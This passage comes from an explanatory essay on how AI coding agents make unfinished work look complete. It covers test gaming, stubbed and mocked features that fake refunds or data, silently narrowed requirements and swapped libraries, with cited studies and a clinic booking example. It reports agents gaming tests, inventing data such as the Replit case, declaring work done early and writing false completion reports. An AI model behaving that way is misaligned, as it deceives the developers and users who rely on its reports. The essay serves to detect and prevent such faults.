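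A pass is weaker evidence if the agent can run the tests as often as it likes. An agent that keeps editing until every test passes pushes both pass rates towards 100%. If both reach it, a pass leaves the probability at 60%, where it started. Pressure to pass tests can also favour a program that does not do the task, as it did in one of Zhao and colleagues' runs. The task was to write a compiler for the C programming language, and a search program kept whichever version did best on the visible tests. One version was a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search program instead kept a 2,900-line table of stored answers to the visible tests. The table passed 97% of those tests and none of the hidden ones.

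Zhao and colleagues also tried showing the agents more tests, including tests of combined features. The difference between the visible and hidden pass rates fell from 35 percentage points to 9 on a database task, but grew by 25 points on the C compiler. Extra tests therefore narrow the gap left by untried inputs most reliably when the agent can't see them, because it also tries to satisfy the tests it can see.

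### Tests that reject acceptable work

Tests can also fail code that follows the intended design. A developer worried about the booking layer might write a test that requires every endpoint to call a function named `upcoming_for`. If the agent had followed the rule but named the function `future_visits`, as the request allowed, the test would still fail.

This has happened on a large scale in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of 500 programming problems from open-source Python projects. For each problem, the model reads a description of what to fix and writes a fix without seeing the tests used to grade it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws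 in the tests or the description for 59.4% of the 138.

In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow because they required particular implementation details. One problem involves making a diagram tool use type hints, which are notes in Python code about what kind of data a variable holds. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which isn't named in the description, so many valid fixes fail before the tests start. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide because they checked for things that weren't in the description. For example, the tests for a mathematics problem cover three faults, but only one is described.

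OpenAI chose problems that a model often failed, so 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. But even if every other problem were sound, about 82 of the 500 (16%) would be flawed. The audit also found that some models had seen problems and solutions in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the reviewers considered almost impossible, and in its reasoning on one of them, it recalled the project's release notes and used them to supply a parameter that the description never required. A model that solves the problem as described can therefore fail a narrow test that another model passes by remembering the original answer.

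Making tests stricter involves the same trade-off. Stricter tests catch more departures from the design, but they also fail code for choices the design left open, and an agent that has to pass them may copy details nobody cares about. A structural rule that limits which part of the program may use the database, without fixing any names, avoids much of this.

### When the old behaviour is the design

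The argument is much weaker when the person in charge wants the software to behave exactly as before. Barr and colleagues note that regression testing, which checks that a change hasn't broken existing functions, assumes that the previous version can serve as the oracle, the standard for correct output. If that assumption holds, nobody has to guess the right answers, and tests written before the agent started work can't share its misunderstandings. Passing a large existing suite is then strong evidence that the software still behaves as it did.

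A recent example is Bun, a set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to translate Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust. Sumner isn't a neutral witness, because he created Bun and works at Anthropic, which bought it in December 2025. About 64 copies of the model worked at once, and the job took 11 days in May 2026. Bun's tests were written in TypeScript, so they could run unchanged on the Rust version. Willison (2026), commenting from outside the project, called this a crucial factor because it gave the agents a fixed standard to work towards.

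The suite makes more than a million checks on each main platform. Sumner reports that all the tests passed on all six platforms, that nobody skipped or deleted any, and that he confirmed they were really running. Claude Code began using the Rust version in June, and Sumner writes that hardly anyone noticed. Willison found signs of the Rust version in his own copy, which supports the claim that Anthropic had shipped it.

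Even so, by July Sumner knew of 19 faults that the translation had introduced, all since fixed. In one, the program crashed instead of returning text when the text was in a particular encoding and had an odd number of bytes. Another came from a placeholder number that an agent had left in the code, which cut the number of file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272. Some real projects exceeded that limit. A third appeared only in release builds, the versions meant for users. The agents had put a necessary step inside a debugging check, which Rust removes from release builds, so the feature still worked in debug builds. These faults involved inputs that the tests had not tried or conditions unlike real use, and 19 is a small number for a program of this size. The count may have risen since, because the stable release came only on 20 August, according to the announcement, *Bun 1.4*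 (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026).

A large test suite can also leave out a whole kind of behaviour. Zhao and colleagues examined another C compiler, which Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision. It passed all of the more than 900 programs in a well-known compiler test suite, but 83.3% of Zhao and colleagues' own hidden tests. Nearly all the failures occurred because the compiler accepted invalid programs, such as one that gives three numbers to a function that takes two. The well-known suite contains only valid programs, so it never checks whether a compiler rejects invalid ones.

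Sumner also wanted to keep Bun's architecture, which the tests couldn't confirm. He and the model therefore wrote a guide that matched patterns in Zig to patterns in Rust. At least two other copies of the model reviewed each piece of work, and Sumner read much of the old and new code side by side. Early on, when he asked for code that compiled, the agents replaced functions that had errors with stubs, so he told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it.

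The rewrite was meant to eliminate memory faults, such as using a piece of memory after the program has released it. Rust's compiler rules out many of these, except in blocks marked "unsafe", where the programmer is partly responsible for preventing them. Piirainen, in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, argues that the number of unsafe blocks suggests the rewrite failed in this aim. Sumner says about 4% of the Rust code is in unsafe blocks and expects the share to fall. He also reports that the new version fixes 128 bugs, some of them memory leaks. In one trial of 2,000 repeated builds, memory use fell from 6,745 MB to 609 MB. That improvement is substantial, and an unsafe block isn't necessarily faulty, so Piirainen's point doesn't settle the matter. But the evidence on both sides comes from reading the code and from new measurements. The Zig version had memory faults despite the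 old test suite, so passing that suite again couldn't show that they were gone.

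## Stubs, mocks and simulated features

In the clinic's booking service, refunds can appear to work even though no code sends a refund request to the payment provider. The developer finds a cancel button, a function with the right name and a passing test, and has little reason to look further.

### A refund that moves no money

Suppose the agent writes this function and this test:

```python
def refund(booking):
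    booking.status = "refunded"
    return "refunded"

def test_refund():
    with patch("payments.provider") as provider:
        provider.refund.return_value = "refunded"
        assert refund(booking) == "refunded"
```

The `patch` line replaces the payment provider with a mock while the test runs. The test sets the mock to answer "refunded", then checks that the function returns "refunded". The function's own last line supplies that word, and the function never contacts the provider, real or fake. A quick reader would assume that the answer came from the mock.

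The demonstration also goes well. When the developer cancels a visit for an imaginary dog, the page shows "Your refund is on its way", as it does whenever the function returns "refunded".

A stricter test would also check that the code called the mock. The function above would fail it, but this one would pass:

```python
def refund(booking):
    try:
        provider.refund(booking.payment_id)
    except Exception:
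        log.warning("refund failed")
    return "refunded"
```

Here the agent didn't have the secret key that identifies the clinic's account to the provider, so it made up a placeholder. The mock accepts any request, whatever the key. By default, a Python mock even accepts calls to functions that the real service doesn't have. The real provider would reject the placeholder, causing an error in the program. The `except` lines would catch that error and log it where nobody at the clinic looks, and the function would still return "refunded".

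One check exposes both versions: cancel a paid booking, then look up the payment in the provider's own records. Payment providers commonly offer a trial system with pretend money, so the check can be an automatic test:

```python
def test_money_comes_back():
    payment = trial.charge(40)
    cancel(book(payment))
    assert trial.lookup(payment.id).refunded == 40
```

The figure in the last line comes from the provider, so the refund function can't produce it without making a refund. Someone who doesn't program can do the same check on the provider's website.

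*Coding behavioral anti-patterns observed from composer2.5 implementation work*, a post on the forum of the code editor Cursor, suggests asking whether the evidence could stay green while the claim is false, which leads to checks of this kind. For both versions of the refund code, it could, until somebody consults the provider. The post is one user's list of complaints and gives no rates, but more careful work has also found passing tests alongside missing behaviour. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a trial of four coding agents, confirmed 13 cases in which an agent claimed more than it had delivered. In one, the agent reported that its single test passed, but its code failed all three hidden tests.

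### Other ways to make a missing feature look finished

An error handler can hide a failure by showing plausible output in place of the real result. DAPLab, a computer science lab at Columbia University, built more than 15 applications with five AI coding tools, including Claude, Cursor and Replit, and recorded what went wrong as of November 2025. One application was a journal with a button that generated an AI summary of the day's entry. The agent used a placeholder key instead of asking for a real one, so every summary request failed, and the app displayed a fixed sentence beginning "Today was a good day" instead. A tester who had just described a good day might not notice. In another example, the app caught the error but left "Generating…" on the screen, which is also a fault but lets the user see that something is wrong. The lab doesn't report how often either happened.

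Invented data can similarly hide a failure. Suppose the clinic's page of pet owners can't connect to the database, so the agent's code shows a dozen made-up owners with believable names and pets. In a demonstration, this looks better than a working page on a new system, which would be empty. The developer can detect the fake data by adding an owner and checking whether the name appears.

A mock can also leak from the tests into the product. The following line chooses between the real payment provider and a fake one:

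```python
provider = RealProvider() if settings.get("payments") == "live" else FakeProvider()
```

Defaulting to the fake is convenient during development because nobody has to configure anything. But if nobody adds the "live" setting to the clinic's public server, real customers will get fake refunds. The line would be safer if a missing setting stopped the program with an error.

Even a check can be a stub. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), a study of silent failures in a system that runs AI agents, describes 67 automatic checks whose code sat under the wrong heading in a configuration file. For months, the system ran an empty piece of code for each one and recorded a pass. The fault came to light only when a violation planted to test a new rule didn't produce a failure. In the same system, an audit printed "all invariants hold" because it counted checks that had failed but ignored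 checks that had crashed. Mutation testing similarly plants faults in code to see whether ordinary tests fail, and at the clinic it could show whether any test depends on the call to the provider.

### When stand-ins are good practice

*Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) follows the testing literature in distinguishing five kinds of stand-in. A dummy has no set behaviour, a stub returns prepared answers, spies and mocks check how the code used them, and a fake is a simplified working version. Programmers informally call all of them mocks. Tests that use them run quickly and give the same result every time. A mock provider can also be set to refuse a refund, which is hard to arrange with a real one, so the developer can see what the site shows the owner when that happens. The main risk is that the real service changes and the mock doesn't, so the tests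 keep passing against behaviour the service no longer has.

Stubs are useful while software is unfinished. With one, the developer can build and try the cancellation page before the provider has approved the clinic's account. Sometimes the stand-in is the whole product. *CUA-Gym* (2026) provides imitation web applications where AI agents can practise using a computer. The applications have no login, use synthetic data, and replace payment processing with a stub that returns predictable answers. These substitutions are documented, and users don't expect real payments.

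A stand-in becomes a silent departure when it takes the place of promised work and carries no label that the person in charge will see. The mock in the clinic's tests doesn't meet the first condition, because nobody asked for tests that move money. A refund stub that the agent describes plainly in its summary doesn't meet the second. A comment in the code saying "connect the provider later" is a weak label, because it only reaches someone who opens that file. An error is harder to overlook:

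```python
def refund(booking):
    raise NotImplementedError("Payment provider not connected")
```

This stub can't pass the agent's test or get through a demonstration, unless other code catches the error.

The same distinction applies to defaults. If a pet's photograph fails to load, showing a paw print instead is sensible because it doesn't mislead anyone about the pet. The default in the refund code leads an owner to expect money that isn't coming.

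### What studies of agents' code have found

Hora and Robbes measured how often coding agents add mocks to tests. They analysed 1,254,878 commits from 2025 in 2,168 GitHub projects, written mainly in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript, that contained configuration files for Claude, Copilot or Cursor. They attributed 48,563 of the commits to agents because these named an agent as author or co-author. To find mocks, they searched the changed test files for new names containing words such as "mock", "stub" or "fake". They checked 100 of the flagged commits by hand and found that 94 did contain mocks.

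| Comparison | Agents | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Commits that add or change tests | 23% | 13% |
| Test commits that add mocks, all projects | 36% | 26% |
| The same, median within 179 projects with at least 50 agent commits | 36% | 28% |
| The same, median within 282 projects with 10 to 49 agent commits | 27% | 24% |

The second row gives the headline result, but the last two are fairer because they compare agents with other contributors to the same project. Hora and Robbes classify the difference as small in the projects where agents were most active and negligible in the rest. Some of the "other" commits may also come from agents that left no trace, which would make the comparison less reliable.

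The study counts mocks without judging whether each was needed, so it can't answer the question in its title, whether agents' tests are over-mocked. Hora and Robbes suggest that tests with mocks may be easier to generate automatically and worse at checking real interactions, but they leave the quality of the tests to future work. They also didn't look for fakes in the product itself. Their search would miss the clinic's first refund function, both because it isn't in a test file and because none of its names suggests that it's a fake.

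Their examples show that a project's own rules can settle how much mocking is too much. The context file of the Browser Use project forbids mocks in tests, except in place of a language model. Agents made five commits there that added mocks, and two didn't seem to fall under the exception. Home Assistant, a home-automation project, instructs agents to mock outside services, so it could require a mock that Browser Use forbids.

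Swallowed errors are closer to the clinic's problem. *AIRA* (Parris, 2026) describes a scanner that searches code for patterns that can hide failure, such as a function that returns "ok" whether or not it saved the data. Parris ran it on 955 files from agents' pull requests and 955 files by human programmers, matched by language and size. It found 0.435 serious problems per file in the agents' code and 0.242 in the human code. Of the six types of problem compared in detail, three were about equally common in both groups, and one, unsupervised background tasks, was more common in the human files (96 findings against 80). The agents' files had more findings of the other two types, mostly in exception handling, where errors get swallowed (263 against 185).

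Agents' files probably do contain more code of this kind, but the size of the excess is uncertain, and 0.435 is not a rate of faked features. Parris made the scanner and chose its checks to fit a theory that training pushes AI models to hide failures. The scanner recognises patterns and can't tell a deliberate fallback from a concealed fault. The two groups of files may also do different jobs, and a program that calls many outside services has more errors to catch than one that does arithmetic. In an earlier pilot with 300 files per group, the overall difference was smaller (0.267 against 0.203), and there was none in Python.

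Parris also asked a language model to review some of the same code. The scanner had flagged seven of its checks in one file and eight in another, but the model passed every one. The scanner could have been wrong about some of them, and Parris used only one model, but the result is a reason not to rely on a second AI system to notice a swallowed error.

Rejected pull requests are a poor place to look for convincing fake features. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) sorted 600 rejected pull requests from agents by hand, with a category for those that contained only setup or scaffolding and no working function. Reviewers can spot an empty feature like that, but they are more likely to merge a convincing fake, which would then never enter the sample. Another 228 of the 600 had no meaningful contact with a human reviewer, so nobody reported what they contained.

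### Invented data at Replit

The best-known case dates from July 2025, when Jason Lemkin, founder of the software entrepreneurs' community SaaStr, was building an app with the AI agent of Replit, a company that lets people create software by describing it. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data, told fibs galore* (2025), Lemkin complained that the agent kept covering up bugs with fake data and reports, and was "lying about our unit test". He also described a database of 4,000 fictional people. Gil's *Replit’s AI Agent Wipes Company’s Codebase During Vibecoding Session* adds that the agent wrote a parallel, fake algorithm that made the system appear to work.

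The case became famous because the agent later deleted the app's live database, but the complaints about fake data came first. The evidence for them is mostly Lemkin's own posts and screenshots. The people in the database were fictional whatever the cause, but "lying" is Lemkin's word, and the agent's apologies in the chat, which several reports quote, don't show why it wrote the code it did.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. Fortune (2025) reports that he announced separate databases for development and live use, better ways to restore earlier versions, and a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change anything. TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* reports that he also said the agent had lacked access to the right internal documents and that a fix was on its way. In its own account,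 SaaStr welcomes most of these changes.

These measures mainly address the deletion and the agent's false statement that the data could not be recovered. Separate databases should also keep invented people out of live records. But an agent confined to a development database can still fill it with fictional customers, write a fake algorithm and report a false test result. One conclusion Lemkin drew, according to TechTarget, was that people who build software this way have to accept a new role as its testers.

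### Which fakes end-to-end tests catch

End-to-end tests catch many fakes. A test that adds an owner, restarts the server and searches for the owner will fail if the page shows invented people or if nothing reaches the database. A test that writes two very different journal entries will fail if both produce the same summary. Each test enters data that the agent's code couldn't have contained in advance, then checks whether that data affects the output.

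Features that depend on an outside service are harder to test in this way. Coding agents often work in a sandbox, a closed environment that may have no internet access. Without it, even perfect refund code can't reach the payment provider, so any test that this code can pass must accept a stand-in's response. Fake code that handles the stand-in the same way will pass too. *CUA-Gym* replaces calls to outside services with changes inside the application so that researchers can verify tasks without a network. An end-to-end test of one of its imitation shops could follow a purchase through to the receipt without involving a payment service.

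The result therefore depends on where the test's outside services come from:

| Fake at the clinic | End-to-end test with a mock provider | End-to-end test with the provider's trial system |
|---|---|---|
| Invented owners | Fails if the test adds an owner and looks for the name | Fails on the same condition |
| Refund code that sends no request | Fails only if the test reads the list of requests the mock received | Fails if the test looks up the payment |
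| Placeholder key and a swallowed error | Passes if the mock accepts any key | Fails if the test looks up the payment, but only a placeholder in the trial settings shows up |
| Fake provider left switched on for customers | Passes | Passes if the test server has the correct setting |

A mock that records requests exposes the simplest fake, and one that rejects bad keys would expose the third if the test also checked what the owner sees. But somebody has to write that behaviour into the mock, and if the agent writes it, the mock will reproduce whatever the agent has misunderstood about the provider.

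Even testing against the trial system misses the problem in the last row, because the fault is in the public server's settings, which the test never touches. The developer can find it after release by paying for an appointment with their own card, cancelling it and checking that the refund arrives, but that covers only one refund on one day. If the clinic also compares its list of refunds with the provider's statement each week, it will notice refunds that the service recorded but the provider never made, including those that fail for reasons no test anticipated.

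## Requirements narrowed without notice

In silent scope narrowing, a coding agent builds the easy part of a requirement and reports the whole as done. Unlike a stub, the code it returns may be real and correct. A developer who checks that every function does its job will then find nothing wrong, because the missing part has no function to check.

### Four ways to narrow a requirement

The simplest way to narrow a requirement is to drop cases. The clinic wants refunds for both card and bank transfer payments, but the agent implements them only for cards. The omission can be much larger. In a DAPLab post about Cline, a coding tool then running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a regular user describes an agent that would promise both the backend (the server side) and the frontend (what users see), build only half, and claim to have followed its plan. The post gives no count of how often this happened.

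An agent can also weaken a quantifier, a word such as "all" or "every" that fixes how much a requirement covers. For example, "all users" becomes "the test user". At the clinic, owners should see all their pets' records, but the agent's page shows only an owner's first pet. The error doesn't show up in testing because the only owner in the test database has one cat. Columbia DAPLab gives a subtler example from a shopping application. The rule is 10% off any order over $40, but the agent's code takes 10% off each item over $40. A single $50 item gets $5 off either way, so a test with one item passes. Three $20 items should get $6 off but get nothing. The lab treats this as a misunderstood rule, and it may well be one, but the effect on the customer is the same.

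Failure handling is easy to omit because a demonstration rarely calls for it. If the clinic asks the service to email any owner whose text can't be delivered, an agent may write the code that sends texts but leave out the email. Tests won't expose the omission if they use a mock that accepts every message.

Finally, the agent may defer part of the work in a comment, such as `# TODO: repeat appointments`, and then report the booking feature as finished. A text search for "TODO" finds the comment in seconds, but the developer has to go back to the request to find the other omissions.

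### Reminders that are right in one time zone

The request asks for reminders in each patient's time zone, and the developer wants them to arrive at nine in the morning on the day before the appointment. The clinic and its server are in London. The agent writes:

```python
def reminder_time(appointment):
    day_before = appointment.start - timedelta(days=1)
    return day_before.replace(hour=9, minute=0)
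```

This function doesn't use the patient's location. It returns a date and an hour without a time zone, and the program that sends the texts treats them as London time, which is correct for patients in London. Vancouver is eight hours behind, so an owner there with a video consultation at 9 a.m. local time on 10 June gets the reminder at 1 a.m. local time on 9 June.

The agent also writes six tests. They cover an ordinary weekday, the first of a month, New Year's Day, a leap day and the two weekends when the clocks change. All of them use patients in London, and all of them pass. Running the same tests on a server in Vancouver wouldn't help, because the function does the same arithmetic wherever it runs. The test data has to include a patient who lives somewhere else:

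```python
def test_reminder_in_vancouver():
    owner = Owner(time_zone="America/Vancouver")
    appointment = Appointment(owner, start=datetime(2026, 6, 10, 17, 0))
    assert reminder_time(appointment) == datetime(2026, 6, 9, 17, 0)
```

The agent's function fails this test because it returns 9:00 instead of 17:00. Anyone who reread the request while writing the tests would probably think to include it, but someone who worked only from the function would not, since nothing in the code suggests that time zones matter. The demonstration doesn't reveal the error either, because the developer's phone is in London.

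### Forty tests and ten requirements

Say the clinic's full specification has ten requirements. The developer goes through them one at a time and looks for code and tests that belong to each:

| Requirement | Code | Tests, all passing |
|---|---|---|
| Owners can book a clinic visit or a video consultation | Yes | 9 |
| Two owners can't book the same slot | Yes | 6 |
| Owners can move a booking | Yes | 7 |
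| Owners can cancel a booking | Yes | 5 |
| Refunds for card payments | Yes | 4 |
| Refunds for bank transfers | None | 0 |
| A reminder the day before | Yes | 6 |
| Reminders at 9 a.m. in the patient's time zone | None | 0 |
| An email if the text can't be delivered | None | 0 |
| Staff can see the day's appointments | Yes | 3 |

Two percentages describe this service:

*test pass rate = tests passed ÷ tests written = 40 ÷ 40 = 100%*

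*requirement coverage = requirements with a passing test ÷ requirements stated = 7 ÷ 10 = 70%*

The agent decides how many tests to write, so it controls the denominator of the pass rate. If it wrote sixty more passing tests of the booking page, the result would be 100 out of 100, but requirement coverage would stay at 70%. Adding the Vancouver test would lower the pass rate to 40 out of 41, or about 98%, even though the developer would learn more about the service.

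Code coverage, the share of the program's lines that the tests run, has a similar flaw. If the tests run all 2,000 lines of the service, coverage is 100%. If the agent then added 100 untested lines to meet the three missing requirements, coverage would fall to about 95%. The more complete service would score lower because coverage, like a mutation score, measures only code that exists.

Requirement traceability means linking each requirement to the code that implements it and to evidence that it works. The table above is a small example. It starts from the request, so a requirement with no code still has a row, which makes the omission visible. Tracing from the code back to the requirements reveals additions that nobody asked for.

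Benchmark designers use the same method. *GameEngineBench* (2026), which sets agents programming tasks in a networked game engine, maps 1,032 of its 1,114 hidden tests to the requirements they check. Of the 821 submissions that built, ran and failed at least one test, 819 failed a test mapped to a named requirement. A developer with such a result knows which requirement to ask about.

A link can still be misleading. The clinic's developer might link the six reminder tests to the time-zone requirement because they check reminder times, and the table would then show 8 out of 10. *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Behaviorally Adequate Test Generation from Software Requirements* (2026) classifies a passing test of this sort as inadequate if it misses faults that the developers' own test catches, even where it arguably satisfies the requirement's wording.

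Developers need evidence beyond the agent's own check of the list. In a session from *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), a developer asked for a full, item-by-item check that a task was complete. The agent said it had checked the documents and code, run its own tests, and found all 10 items in place. When the developer tried the feature, it returned an error because the database lacked a required column.

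The list may also be incomplete, particularly if an agent wrote it. *DVBench* (2026), a benchmark for checking hardware designs, measures this by comparing an agent's list of features with a reference list. Precision is the share of the agent's entries that are correct, and recall is the share of the required behaviours that those entries cover. An agent that listed only the seven finished requirements above would have 100% precision and 70% recall. It could then truthfully report that it had built and tested everything on its list. So the person who made the request should check the list before the work starts.

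### Anthropic's feature list

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) describes an attempt to have Claude build a copy of the company's chat website, claude.ai, over many sessions, each of which began with no memory of the last. Given only a short prompt, Claude Opus 4.5 tended to attempt the whole site at once. It would run out of context, the limited amount of text a model can work with at one time, and leave a half-built feature that it had to make sense of in the next session. Later in a project, it would start a new session, see how much already existed, and declare the job done. It also marked features as complete after running unit tests or calling the server directly, without noticing that they didn't work for a user.

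In the new arrangement, a first session expanded the prompt into a file of more than 200 features. Each entry, as Anthropic's example shows, had a description, steps for checking the feature and a `passes` field that began as false. Later sessions worked on one feature at a time. Their instructions allowed them to change only the `passes` field and described removing or editing tests as unacceptable because it could lead to missing or faulty features. Before marking a feature as passing, the agent had to use the website through a browser, as a person would.

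Every feature is listed as failing at the start, so the total is fixed before anyone writes code. Halfway through, the list shows about 100 of 200 features passing, while a test suite that grew along with the code could show 100% the whole time. A new session can still declare the job done, but the file will list the unfinished features as failing.

Anthropic says that the browser checks improved performance dramatically, though it gives no figures. But Claude couldn't see the browser's own alert boxes, and features that relied on them tended to have more faults. The restrictions on editing the list were instructions in a prompt, so the agent could have broken them. Anthropic chose JSON for the file partly because the model was less likely to overwrite it than ordinary formatted text. A long list written at the start can also contain mistakes. In the talk *How to Build Agents That Run for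 Hours (Without Losing the Plot)*, Anthropic employees Prabaker and Wilson (2026) acknowledge that hundreds of predetermined features could force later sessions to carry out bad design decisions.

In later guidance, Anthropic assigns building and checking to different agents. One agent turns a short prompt into a specification. Before each piece of work is coded, a builder and an evaluator agree in writing what "done" means, and the evaluator later tests the running program against that agreement. The agreement for the level editor of a video-game maker had 27 criteria.

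Anthropic also tried a simpler version, with a single evaluation after each build, on a music production program. In its first review, the evaluator praised the design but found that several core features were for display only. For instance, users couldn't drag clips along the timeline, although the specification explicitly called for it. Without the specification, the evaluator would have had little reason to object. In its second review, it found that the recording button switched on and off without capturing any sound.

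Early versions of the evaluator found real problems but dismissed them as unimportant and approved the program anyway. Anthropic needed several rounds of changes to the instructions to correct this. The evidence for the approach is a handful of demonstrations by Anthropic, which sells the model, with no controlled comparison. Some of the original failures have also changed with newer models. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would finish tasks early as it neared its context limit, a behavior that had largely disappeared in Opus 4.5. But the newer Opus 4.6 still left out specified features when it built the music program.

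### How benchmarks count a half-built requirement

Several benchmarks from 2026 score agents requirement by requirement, including partial credit for requirements that are only partly met. In *SWE-Recreation*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) had agents explore a real website or phone app through its user interface and then rebuild it. The benchmark covers 54 applications with 1,446 hidden requirements in total. An AI judge tries each requirement on the copy and gives full credit if it works, 0.5 if it partly works, 0.25 for a placeholder and nothing if it is broken. The best of five systems averaged 0.530 on this scale, but none fully reproduced more than 22.9% of the requirements. Both figures are accurate, but a developer who saw only the 0.530 might think that half of the software was finished.

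These figures don't measure how often agents silently narrow requirements. The agents never saw the requirements, so they may have failed to discover a feature rather than decided to skip it, and the benchmark's grading covers only the software, not what the agent reported. The judge's reliability is also uncertain, since the human experts reviewed only 20 samples of its grading.

*SWE-Clar* (2026) tests whether agents can clarify a client's incomplete request and then build the software. In its main score, a task earns 1 if the software passes every hidden acceptance test and 0 if it fails any. It also reports a separate pass rate for each requirement. *JoyFrontBench* (2026) marks some criteria as mandatory, which is useful where an average could hide the loss of something essential. For the clinic, a missing refund matters much more than a missing calendar colour. *Benchmarking Coding Agents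 under Evolving Requirements* (2026) adds requirements in stages and makes each new version pass the checks for earlier requirements too, so an agent can't quietly narrow an old feature to make room for a new one.

### What disclosure changes

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, published by Anthropic on 5 February 2026, describes a much larger project and acknowledges that it left requirements unfinished. Carlini had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a C compiler from scratch. He asked that it have no dependencies, be compatible with the established compiler GCC, and be able to compile the Linux operating system. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents produced 100,000 lines of code at a cost of just under $20,000. The compiler passed 99% of most compiler test suites, built a version of Linux that starts on three processor families, and ran the video game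 Doom.

Carlini then listed what the compiler couldn't do. Linux needs a small piece of 16-bit code to start on the x86 processors common in PCs. The agents' compiler produced more than 60 KB of code for this step, but the limit is 32 KB, so it calls GCC for that part, which Carlini describes as cheating. Its assembler and linker, the tools that turn compiled code into a finished program, were still faulty, and the demonstration video used GCC's. It couldn't build every project he tried, and the programs it produced ran more slowly with every optimisation on than GCC's with all of them off. He tried hard to fix several of these faults, but new features and fixes frequently broke things that already worked.

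The compiler falls short of the brief on independence from other software and on compatibility. A reader who had seen only the 99% result and the working copy of Linux could easily have assumed that it met both requirements. The list corrects that assumption without diminishing the achievement. Willison's *The Claude C Compiler* quotes a review of the published code by Chris Lattner, creator of the compiler tools LLVM and Clang, who was generally impressed and compared the compiler to a competent textbook implementation. But a human researcher wrote the list of limits after two weeks of close attention, so the project doesn't show that the agents would have reported them unprompted.

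Other evidence suggests that coding agents often report their work inaccurately. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from real sessions against the record of what the agent had done. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them, or 37%. Not all of these concern narrowed requirements, since the count includes faulty technical explanations and misreported test results. In a separate set of 339 claims that agents withdrew after a user challenged them, 69% overstated the success of the task. Sorting out such a problem took an average of 4.3 more user messages and almost 13 minutes of the agent's time, but the sample includes only problems that somebody noticed.

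Coding agents seem to be more reliable when they admit that work is unfinished than when they claim it is complete. *AgentSWE* (2026), which asks coding agents to build other AI agents, found nine reports that the record did not support, and all nine claimed completion. Another 21 reports admitted partial completion or failure, and the record contradicted none of them. The numbers are small, but the pattern makes sense because an agent gains little by falsely reporting that work is unfinished. A developer short of time is therefore better off checking the items reported as finished.

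Asking questions afterwards only partly makes up for a poor report. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026) used the same questions to compare how much about the state of a task could be recovered from the agent's reports and from the full record of its work. The reports scored 0.520 and the record 0.927. An agent may answer well if asked about time zones, but a developer who has read "reminders: done" has no reason to ask.

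Disclosure lets the developer decide what to do next, as with an openly reported refund stub, though it doesn't by itself correct the reminder time for the owner in Vancouver. A developer who is told that "reminders go out at 9 a.m. London time, so patients elsewhere will get them at the wrong hour" can open the service to local patients first or switch off reminders for video consultations. The note includes the requirement, what is missing and who is affected. The developer could miss it among thirty notes about trivial matters, so the agent should list omissions that break a stated requirement first.

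### Delivering a small part first

One could defend the agent by saying that good programmers also start with the easy part. They build a small part of the system that works from end to end, let users try it, and then extend it. If the clinic's texts don't arrive at all, it is better to find out while serving only London patients than after a week's work on time zones. Anthropic built its harness on the same principle because its agents did worse when they attempted everything at once.

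The defence is a good reason for the agent to deliver London reminders on the first day, but not for it to report the time-zone requirement as done. If the agent reports that seven of the clinic's ten requirements are finished and three are waiting, the developer can object to the order. But when the agent narrows the requirements silently, the list in effect shrinks to seven, and nobody plans to build the rest.

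A slice also has to allow for features that will be added later. If the new service stores every appointment in London time without recording a time zone, and never asks owners where they live, adding time zones will mean changing the database and contacting everyone who has already registered. The developer may accept that extra work to open a week earlier, but needs to hear about it before the first owner signs up.

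## Libraries swapped, added or invented

Even if the agent meets all ten of the clinic's requirements, it may build the service with different libraries than the developer chose. A project lists its outside packages in a file called a manifest, and a package manager, such as pip for Python or npm for JavaScript, downloads them from a public registry. A coding agent can change the manifest by replacing a library that the request named, adding a package that nobody asked for, changing a version, or naming a package that doesn't exist.

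### Replacing a named library

In the earlier example, the developer names a library for sending text messages and the agent uses another. The build succeeds as long as the replacement installs and the code calls it correctly. The tests check that each reminder has the right time and wording, and the code can pass them with either library.

The loss to the developer depends on why they chose the first library, and some of the possible reasons have no effect on how the program runs. Some licences require anyone who distributes a program containing the library to publish the program's source code, which would matter if the clinic planned to sell its booking service to other practices. The clinic's security adviser may have reviewed only the first library, and a support contract may cover only one of the two.

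Sometimes the purpose of a task is to change libraries. Suppose the maintainers of the old messaging library have abandoned it, and the developer asks the agent to move the service to the library's successor. If the agent only wraps the old library in functions with new names, every reminder goes out and every test passes, but the clinic still depends on abandoned code.

### Adding a package nobody requested

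The clinic's request rules out new packages. The agent could still add one to format dates, and the tests would pass. Someone would then have to watch that package and its dependencies for security fixes. If its code goes to the user's browser, pages would also take longer to load. In *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026) point out that a new library can duplicate something the project already has without causing any test to fail. One task they propose is to repair date handling without adding dependencies, in a project that already contains a suitable library. An agent that installed a second one could pass the same tests.

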